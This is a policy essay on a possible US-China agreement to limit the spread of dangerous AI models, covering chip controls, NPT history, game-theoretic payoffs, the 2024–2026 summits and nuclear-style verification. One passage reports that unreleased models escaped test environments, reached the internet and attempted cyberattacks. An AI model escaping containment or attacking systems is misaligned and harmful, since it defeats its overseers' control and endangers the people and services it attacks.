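Supporters of chip controls can point out that even a short delay is useful. UK AISI treats the lag behind closed models as time for defenders to prepare, much as Schneider does. But people repair software slowly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. A few months' lead therefore helps only if companies and public services also install updates much faster.

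Chips also limit how many copies of a model someone can run. A gang with 64 chips might run K3 for its own use, while a government with 64,000 could run a thousand such copies and attack or search for flaws on a much larger scale. This supports Schneider's expectation that the most serious hacking will remain mostly the work of governments. Limiting copies gives less protection against biological attacks, since a would-be poisoner might need only one long series of good answers.

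Few developers can make a frontier model, and that is the most useful fact for a joint regime. The strongest open-weight models come from a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, with large clusters and experienced staff. Chip controls help keep the number of such companies small, especially in third countries. But they do not stop a company that already has the chips from releasing its model's weights publicly, and a single release can undo years of work to keep chips from others.

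Premise 4 therefore holds for training frontier models and running them on a large scale, but it fails for anyone who can make do with a published model a few months behind the frontier. Closing that gap requires a joint rule on release, since neither government can enforce such a rule on the other's companies. Chip controls would still be necessary, because without them developers in third countries could train dangerous models sooner and publish the weights themselves.

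With both measures in place, dangerous abilities would still spread through distillation, theft and better algorithms, but more slowly, and usually to people with some chips and expertise of their own. The rule would have to be in force before a company publishes the first model that fails the tests.

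## Why rival powers cooperate against proliferation

Premise 5 is that the United States and China would both gain from an agreement and can reach one while they compete. The main support for this premise is that Washington and Moscow agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. But they took 22 years to reach that agreement, and in the meantime each gave nuclear help to some of its allies.

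### Why the superpowers colluded

Scholars commonly explain the NPT either as a grand bargain, in which most countries willingly gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament, or as a cartel that the superpowers forced on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two in a game-theoretic model. In the model, some states want the bomb whatever others do, so the superpowers have to coerce them. Coercion takes resources, and the superpowers have enough only if most other states comply willingly.

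The two superpowers also had to coerce states jointly, because an ally that Washington alone threatened to abandon over a weapons programme could turn to Moscow. Julia Macdonald, a reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, explains that the superpowers colluded partly to share the burden of enforcement and partly to avoid being exploited by each other. Each therefore had to refuse help and reassurance to any state seeking the bomb, even one that might have become a useful ally. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding privately, sometimes disguised it, and acted to the detriment of other states.

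In return, each superpower kept more control over its own alliance. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China, once a Soviet ally, tested one in 1964 and was fighting Soviet troops on their shared border by 1969. Coe and Vaynman think both superpowers turned against proliferation because these allies had acquired nuclear weapons and become difficult. Until well into the 1960s, each superpower had seen advantages in letting selected clients have such weapons.

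In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin describes a US policy of slowing, halting and reversing the spread of the bomb among friends and foes alike. In *To Stem the Tide* (2015), he writes that Washington threatened West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan with pariah status or worse if they built nuclear weapons, and rewarded them with protection if they did not. He thinks the main motive was to preserve American freedom of action, since even a weak state with a bomb can limit what the United States does abroad.

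### From the Baruch Plan to the NPT

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, wanted the United States to destroy its weapons first.

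The plan failed. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Andrei Gromyko, who had represented Moscow in the talks, later wrote that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

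Neither superpower was strict with its allies in the decade that followed. Moscow agreed in 1957 to help China build a bomb, then withdrew its help two years later. Washington began to share nuclear weapons with its European allies after the crises of 1956 and 1957 shook NATO. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the forum, notes that American control over some of these weapons became dangerously weak, as a congressional committee found when it inspected the bases in 1960.

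The United States then proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several NATO countries. American officials hoped a share in the fleet would keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb, but Soviet officials feared it would bring West Germany closer to having one.

Serious talks on a treaty began in Geneva in 1965 but soon stalled, because the American draft left room for an alliance nuclear force and the Soviet draft ruled it out. By the end of 1966 Washington had given up on the force, and the two sides had largely agreed on the wording of Article I, which bans transfers of nuclear weapons, or of control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", including alliances. The United States interpreted this as still allowing it to keep nuclear bombs at bases in Europe as long as it controlled them in peacetime. Moscow knew of this interpretation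 and did not challenge it.

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of the Nonproliferation Treaty. They left the article on inspections blank because West European governments wanted their own agency, Euratom, to keep inspecting their nuclear plants. A compromise on that article was reached in January 1968, and governments began signing the treaty that July, with West Germany following in 1969. Both superpowers had made concessions, as the United States gave up its proposed NATO nuclear fleet and the Soviet Union accepted the American nuclear bombs already in Europe.

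The two powers kept working together after the treaty took effect. In August 1977 Moscow told Washington that a Soviet satellite had found what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed that the site was suspicious, and Western governments pressed South Africa, which abandoned the test. Moscow also used the affair for propaganda, publicly accusing the West of helping South Africa. South Africa later built six bombs in secret, which it gave up as the Cold War ended.

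Nuti doubts that trouble with allies was the main cause of this cooperation. He thinks the decisive change was that the Soviet Union became able to strike American territory, which made sharing weapons with allies far more dangerous for the United States. Both superpowers also wanted to stabilise Europe. Moscow's main concern was always West Germany. Nuti quotes a Soviet diplomat who said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war.

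The exceptions to the policy support Nuti's argument. Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and India looked useful as a counterweight to China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said Washington would set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme "for the time being" because it had more urgent business there. But fear of West Germany can't explain the warning about South Africa, which came years after West Germany had signed. Mutual vulnerability probably explains why the superpowers reached agreement in the 1960s, and Coe and Vaynman's theory better explains why they kept cooperating afterwards.

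### China's path into the treaty

China was one of the targets of this cooperation. Gavin recounts that the United States asked the Soviet Union to join it in strikes on the Chinese nuclear programme. The Soviets were not interested at the time, but during the border fighting of 1969 Soviet officials sounded out the Americans about a Soviet strike.

Beijing condemned the NPT as a discriminatory device for preserving the two superpowers' monopoly. In the early 1960s, it had argued that the bomb threatened peace in imperialist hands but protected it in socialist ones. Yet the treaty would have favoured China, which had tested a bomb before the 1967 cut-off and could have joined as a nuclear-weapon state from the start. Despite this privilege, China stayed out of the system its rivals had designed until 24 years after the treaty opened.

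China's interests changed after it opened its economy. It wanted foreign reactors and joined the IAEA in 1984. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, it also wanted to end its diplomatic isolation. France, the other nuclear power outside the Nonproliferation Treaty, announced in June 1991 that it would join. China did the same in August and acceded in March 1992.

China's nuclear exports took longer to change. In the mid-1990s, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges. The United States threatened sanctions, and in May 1996 China promised not to help any nuclear facility that was not under IAEA safeguards. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

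Macdonald asks whether China will share the Soviet Union's desire to collude with the United States, and points out that Coe and Vaynman designed their model for a world with two superpowers. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that the nuclear nonproliferation regime depends on. In AI, however, the United States and China are much further ahead of everyone else, so a two-player model fits better.

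### The AI version as a game

Suppose each government can either restrain its companies or let them release what they like. Restraint means testing the companies' models, keeping dangerous ones closed and letting the other government check. The numbers in the table are invented to show the logic. Higher numbers are better, and the American result comes first.

| | China restrains | China releases |
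|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **United States releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country starts with 5. If only one side releases, it gains 2 in customers and influence, and the other loses 2. Criminals and terrorists who use the released models also do harm worth 3 to each country. If both sides release, their commercial gains cancel out and the harm to each rises to 4.

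If Washington expects Beijing to restrain its companies, its payoff is 5 if it does the same and 4 if it lets its own companies release. Beijing faces the same choice, so mutual restraint is stable, meaning neither side can do better by changing course alone. Mutual release is also stable, because a government that restrains alone gets 0 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think the whole US-Chinese competition in AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

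In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on how far it trusts the other to cooperate. With these numbers, Washington should restrain its companies only if it thinks Beijing is more than 50% likely to restrain its own. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact can work without trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

### When restraint stops being stable

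The answer changes if a government believes that a short lead in AI would bring lasting dominance. Suppose it values the gain from going its own way at 6 instead of 2. It would then get 8 by breaking the agreement and 5 by keeping it, so it would choose to break the agreement. If both governments think this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both keep it than that both break it.

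One government that believes in lasting dominance is enough to ruin the agreement. If only Washington believes in it, Beijing will expect Washington to defect and will let its own companies release their models too, leaving both with a payoff of 1. Even a mistaken belief can have this effect, as Karl Mueller points out in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate how much artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most valuable work, would add to its military power.

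A government seeking dominance would have little reason to publish weights, since its rival could download them. It would more likely skip the tests, refuse inspections or keep chips from the other side. It would also lose less under a nonproliferation agreement than under a pause, because it could keep training stronger models.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition to develop AGI. Its simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of AI to others. In the table, these dangers correspond to greater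 harm from leaks, which makes breaking the agreement less attractive.

The agreement can also break down if a release harms one side less than the other. Suppose that a release by either side lowers the US payoff by 3 but China's by only 1, perhaps because Beijing controls its internet more tightly. China would then get 6 by releasing alone and 5 under mutual restraint, so it would release. Washington could change that by offering a concession worth slightly more than 1 to China, such as looser chip controls. Before counting the concession, the United States would gain 4 from the deal, since it gets 5 under mutual restraint and at most 1 if China releases. A deal is therefore possible if the concession lowers the US payoff by less than 4.

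If both governments think the dangers are small, they may have nothing to agree on. A comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this case "Deadlock". Each side thinks catastrophe is very unlikely and values winning more than it fears losing, so both prefer a race to a mutual pause. A similar deadlock could arise over open-weight models if each government valued their benefits more than it feared their misuse.

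The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly are more optimistic. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state. The argument holds only if each government believes that unrestrained AI would seriously harm its own country, expects the other to comply, and does not value a lead enough to break the agreement to get one.

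The third assumption is the easiest to support through the design of an agreement. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that governments can verify and independently audit limits on frontier AI. The first assumption is the weakest, because no inspection can show a government that a lead would be worth little. Martin and Kelly also rely on it more than Mallaby does, because they want to restrain the development of frontier models, which would limit the race itself, while Mallaby would mainly restrict release.

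### Conditions for cooperation

An agreement will last only if both governments fear the spread of AI more than they value the freedom to release it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence between great powers but could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) expect that AI systems will become easier for others to copy as the two powers advance, and think that cooperation would make misuse easier to prevent.

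This fear differs from the one behind the NPT. The superpowers worried mostly about other states, including their own allies, and Gavin thinks that deterrence made a nuclear attack close to suicidal even for terrorists. Criminals with a copied AI model are harder to deter, which gives Washington and Beijing a better reason to cooperate. But neither has an equivalent of West Germany to focus on. If Coe and Vaynman are right that the superpowers learned the dangers of proliferation from experience, the two governments may not act until after a serious attack, when the model that made it possible could already be on thousands of computers.

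The balance of power also matters. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. Mutual vulnerability did not require equal arsenals. In 1968 the United States still had about three times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, but each could do the other unacceptable harm.

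China may therefore be able to accept a gap in AI, but probably not one that an agreement makes permanent. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will reject any deal to control the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. The Baruch Plan failed for much the same reason. A nonproliferation agreement has the advantage that China could keep trying to catch up. But closer competition would not necessarily be safer. Hatz also discusses a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

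Each government also needs power over those who could spread the technology. Those who could spread nuclear weapons were mostly allies, and the United States could offer them protection in return for restraint. Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, describes this exchange as central to American alliances for seven decades, but notes that it began to be re-examined under the first Trump administration. In AI, private companies matter more than allies. Beijing can order its companies not to release model weights, but American courts might stop Washington from doing the same.

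Companies might cooperate for commercial reasons. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. That aim differs from keeping AI from outsiders, but the motives they describe apply to both. Companies have joined restrictive groups before to earn higher prices and to avoid losing access to valuable markets. A company that sells access to a closed model would gain from a ban on free competing models, while one that depends on publishing weights would lose.

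Finally, each side needs a way to punish cheating. In the version where both governments value a lead at 6, if they play repeatedly and any cheating ends the agreement for good, a cheat gains 3 at once (8 instead of 5) but loses 4 in every later round (1 instead of 5). Restraint lasts if each government values the next round at least three-sevenths, or about 43%, as much as the current one. A round is the time the other side needs to notice the cheating and respond, so slow detection makes cheating more attractive.

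Repetition does not help rivals cooperate if the first to cheat wins permanently, because there is no later round in which to punish the cheating. In Root's models, repeated play makes the competition worse. This could happen if a lead from one round carries over into the next.

An agreement on open-weight models would have to punish cheating by withholding future benefits, because nobody can recall published weights. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. Chips suit this well, because China would need new ones every year to keep up, and a supplier can cut off access to rented chips at once. China's most direct response to American cheating would be to let its companies publish their models again, though that would also give dangerous models to criminals who could attack China.

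## Chip controls and the US-Chinese talks

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022 and has held official talks with Beijing about the dangers of AI since May 2024. Both policies bear on premise 5, that the two powers would gain from an agreement and can reach one while they compete. The two countries have talked while competing, but they have not yet agreed on anything that would keep anyone from getting a capable model or a large cluster of chips.

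### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Biden administration issued the first controls a month before ChatGPT came out. McGuire told Mallaby in their Council on Foreign Relations episode that officials expected AI to improve quickly as developers used more compute. He was not certain of this himself, but thought the controls were worth having either way. The legal method came from the first Trump administration, which in 2020 stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei on the grounds that TSMC relied on American technology. Biden's officials applied the same reasoning to all of China, but only for certain types of chip.

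Nvidia then designed weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. In October 2023 Washington tightened the limits to cover them, and Nvidia produced an even weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 Washington also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory. China replied the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons.

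In its last weeks, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But it did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, and in the meantime exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

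President Trump has also changed course on individual chips. He blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. McGuire calls this policy incoherent because the administration's AI plan describes compute as a strategic resource that adversaries must not obtain. He expected the H200 sales to give China a massive boost, though in spring 2026 he did not think any of the chips had arrived yet.

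Chinese companies have since shown little interest in the H200. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" for the chip, still the most advanced that China could buy under licence. He said this was because Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips. But these companies constantly complain of a shortage of compute, so the weak demand may reflect a political preference for Chinese suppliers more than a lack of need.

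On 16 November 2026, as Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department announced its latest chip curb, a rule against the remote use of advanced chips by Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Commerce's export bureau, BIS, disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, so Treasury Secretary Bessent's department was drafting chip restrictions while he led the AI talks with China.

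A scandal had just increased the pressure for tougher controls. The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips. Bessent complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the administration was already holding back on enforcement to preserve good relations, without getting anything specific in return.

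Congress may leave the president less room to bargain. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, have the Commerce Department track the chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. A president who needed Congress's approval for each large sale could not easily promise China more chips.

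### China's response

Beijing objects to the controls in principle and on behalf of its companies. In June 2026 a Commerce Ministry spokesperson, He Yongqian, said that the United States had repeatedly abused export controls under the pretext of national security (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). After the November rule, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" refers to American rules that bind companies in other countries.

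The Commerce Ministry went further and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) gives the statement in English, and 每经网's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026) has the Chinese text. Both ministries said the rule contradicted what the two presidents had agreed, but neither specified which agreement it meant. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists the results of the earlier 2026 summits as a tariff framework, new bodies for trade and investment, better communication about AI risks, and a longer trade truce. None of these limits chip controls, so the ministries probably had in mind the general promise of stable relations.

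Chinese state media and commentators doubt American motives for holding AI talks. According to Asia Times, they argued before the September summit that Washington had sought talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected further curbs would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

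The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team of technical experts. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans set out the gravest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The two governments announced no joint measures.

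McGuire was then working on China and technology at the White House, so he is well informed but not neutral. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a more sympathetic explanation of the mismatch. China's science, industry and internet agencies played a supporting role in the talks. Beijing seems to have treated the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of security risks. On this account, the Chinese delegates raised chip controls because these were a large part of the relationship they had come to discuss.

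In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included the statement in their written accounts of the meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, point out that neither side made its policy depend on the other's. Each already thought it unwise to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so they only had to negotiate when and how to say so publicly. McGuire also considers the statement sensible but doubts it can serve as a model, because he can't think of another military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

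### Three summits in 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 revived the talks. When Trump visited Beijing in May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". This nonproliferation aim was close to what Mallaby had proposed. The Chinese account was vaguer. Guo confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that he also spoke of the need for the two leading AI powers to work together.

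In early September, Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. A few days before Xi arrived in Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The agenda also included trade, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

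The two presidents approved that proposal at the White House on 24 September. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes both governments' written accounts. In its fact sheet, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. It promised the next exchange by November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries can continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

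Xi also complained about American restrictions, though without mentioning chips. He said the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to the original Chinese account, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* by 李 and 颜 (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

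The alert channel has no published rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Lonergan classes the channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other. She writes that they are not arms control because they restrain neither country's AI and include no verification or enforcement.

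After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, the two sides gave different accounts of what they had agreed. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations and that humans should always be involved. Xinhua's report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), says Xi called more broadly for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither chips nor any agreement on military use. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work.

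Trump made a larger claim the next day, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to develop AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). On the day of the meeting, however, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he opposed worldwide regulation. The two positions are compatible if he wants rules only for the United States and China, but he has not said what those rules would be.

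| Meeting | What both sides reported | What only one side reported | Bearing on the spread of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A first dialogue | US: Chinese delegates focused on chip controls | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Nothing of substance | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | US: a protocol to keep models from non-state actors | Direct, but only in Bessent's account |
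| Washington, September 2026 | More dialogue and a channel for incidents | China: joint prevention of misuse | Indirect |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | General willingness to cooperate on AI | US: humans involved in major military decisions, and joint safety rules | None stated |

None of these agreements limits compute, commits either country to keep chips from third countries, or restricts the publication of model weights. The meetings support premise 5 only for steps that require little sacrifice from either side. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead on the day the new chip rule took effect, which suggests that the two countries can cooperate despite open rivalry. But neither government has yet shown that it would accept a limit on what its own companies may release.

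### The proposal to trade chips for safety

Mallaby would loosen some chip controls in exchange for such a limit. He told McGuire that American policy had so far relied on pressure and that he wanted to try incentives. His conversations in Beijing and Hangzhou had convinced him that Washington was too quick to write China off.

He compared this assumption to American politicians' old argument that cutting emissions was pointless while China kept building coal plants. China has since become a leading producer of electric cars and solar panels. McGuire replied that China's coal use still rises every year. China's investment in clean energy helped its industry and made it less dependent on foreign fuel, so the comparison suggests that Beijing will restrict AI models where that also serves its own interests.

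McGuire's main objection, that joint management would be riskier than a large American lead, rests on distrust. In his view, the Chinese government treats the United States as its chief adversary, and both governments would use AI to advance their own vision of the world. He also worries that China has more energy and data and might adopt AI faster. If better chips then helped China overtake the United States, Washington would have to trust Beijing to keep its promises. This is a strong argument against handing over chips in advance, but a weaker one against a rule on publishing weights, because each government would keep control of its own companies and the United States could keep its lead.

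He also expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI as a form of arms control, which it distrusts. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders also have no memory of an event like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into their first agreements on crisis communications and nuclear testing. But China's attitude to such agreements can change with its interests, as it did when China joined the NPT after years of denouncing it.

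McGuire's third objection is that China should be willing to cooperate on common interests without getting chips in return. Neither government wants a terrorist to build a biological weapon with a downloaded model. He cites permissive action links, the coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States cooperated quietly with Moscow on these locks during the Cold War because neither side wanted anyone to steal or misuse the other's weapons, but it never helped Moscow build better bombs.

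This reasoning works for security measures and testing methods, which China can adopt with little sacrifice. Giving up open-weight models would be a much larger sacrifice, and Beijing might want compensation even if it agreed about the danger. However, the Commerce Ministry's October draft suggests that China may restrict some models without compensation.

McGuire recommends "maximum pressure" instead of a trade. The United States would close the loopholes in its chip controls and talk to China only about safety. He estimates that this could increase the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24 months. He argues that if China feared American AI, it would want limits on it and would accept some limits of its own, and that it would comply because it expected the United States to catch it cheating. He rejects waiting for a disaster to change Beijing's mind.

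McGuire's plan fits poorly with his account of Chinese thinking. Strategists who believe that the Soviet Union lost by making concessions from a weak position would probably resist making them from an even weaker one. Pressure may also give Chinese companies that lack chips more reason to publish weights. McGuire expects that slowing Chinese developers would also slow the release of dangerous open-weight models, but that would only buy some time.

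It is also less clear than it was in 2022 which chips China would want in exchange. The weak demand for the H200 suggests that Beijing would not give up much for more of them. It might value access to rented chips, foreign memory or chipmaking equipment more highly. Access to rented chips suits a bargain best because it is the easiest to withdraw, whereas a machine already in a Chinese factory is hard to take back. The November rule has just restricted remote access, which angered Beijing but also gave Washington a new concession to offer.

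### Throttling and the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier AI. Their calls followed several incidents in which unreleased models escaped from test environments, got onto the internet and attempted cyberattacks, including the attack on Hugging Face. A slowdown goes beyond nonproliferation, and American companies would be reluctant to slow down for long if Chinese competitors kept going.

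Simon Goldstein and Salib address this problem in their October article. They do not expect China to accept permanent second place, so they want the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling" China's AI to bring about a deal. Washington would give up throttling in exchange for a pace that both sides accept. Chip controls are the obvious means of carrying out such a threat. The proposal uses pressure, as McGuire's does, but offers relief from it as part of the deal, as Mallaby's does.

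A conditional threat works only if the other side believes that it will suffer if it refuses and that the pressure will stop if it agrees. Washington's record is poor on both counts. It blocked H20 sales to China and allowed them again three months later, which makes its threats less convincing. It approved the H200 and then restricted Chinese access to rented chips within a year, so Beijing might also doubt that any relief would last. The two governments could reduce this problem by trading small steps one at a time, such as a few months of access to rented chips for each Chinese model that passed a joint test before release.

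### Keeping the two subjects apart

Other American analysts would leave chips out of the talks. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that Washington should reject "chips for safety" in 2026 as it did in 2024. He thinks China now has its own reasons to discuss the most extreme risks. For example, the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. Singer wants the two governments to compare how they test models without revealing the prompts that make a model give up sensitive data or any biological knowledge that could help an attacker.

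MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and they want no bargaining at all. Each government would describe how it assesses and reduces a few technical risks, and would decide for itself what to adopt. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie calls this approach "parallel". It avoids a repeat of the Geneva talks, where one side came to discuss safety and the other to discuss trade, and it requires little trust at the start.

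But MacCarthy and Schonander also advise American officials not to use the talks to press China on open-weight models, since Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. They may well be right about Beijing's reaction, but their advice would leave out a rule on open-weight models, which a nonproliferation agreement needs most, at least until years of technical exchanges had built some trust. Mallaby's estimate implies that companies would already have published the first dangerous models by then.

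In practice, the two governments have not kept chip controls separate from their talks on AI. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai point out that trade negotiators now coordinate the AI talks on both sides, because they meet often and know each other. The scholars expect the talks to cover export controls as well as the governance of models. A commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing is more critical of both governments. It notes that China has not published a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to propose most of the topics. It also warns that rivalry will overshadow the talks unless both governments' policies match their stated aims.

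Officials who can negotiate a tariff cut may not be able to judge whether a model is dangerous. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and act on the results. In Washington, the Treasury runs the dialogue with China, but the expertise in evaluating models is at the Commerce Department, whose CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking skills.

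## How compliance could be checked

Premise 6 is that the United States and China can each check that the other is complying. How hard this is depends on what they promise. A ban on publishing dangerous models needs few inspectors, because breaches are public. It is harder to check that a company tested a closed model before selling access to it, and hardest to show that nobody has trained a model in secret. Mallaby's agreement would let both powers train what they liked, so neither would have to search the other's territory for secret training runs. They would need to check tests and releases at home and the flow of chips to third countries. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would also require them to search for secret training runs.

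### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

IAEA safeguards consist largely of bookkeeping. A country declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. Operators record everything that enters or leaves, and about once a year they measure what they have. Inspectors then work out a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result should be close to zero. Inspectors test the operator's figures by comparing records, counting containers, weighing a random selection and sending samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements in places such as spent-fuel ponds.

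IAEA safeguards aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time to respond. A significant quantity is roughly enough for one bomb (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). The time allowed for detection depends on how much work is still needed to turn the material into a bomb. The goal is to detect a loss within about one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA can't punish a country, but its board can report one to the UN Security Council.

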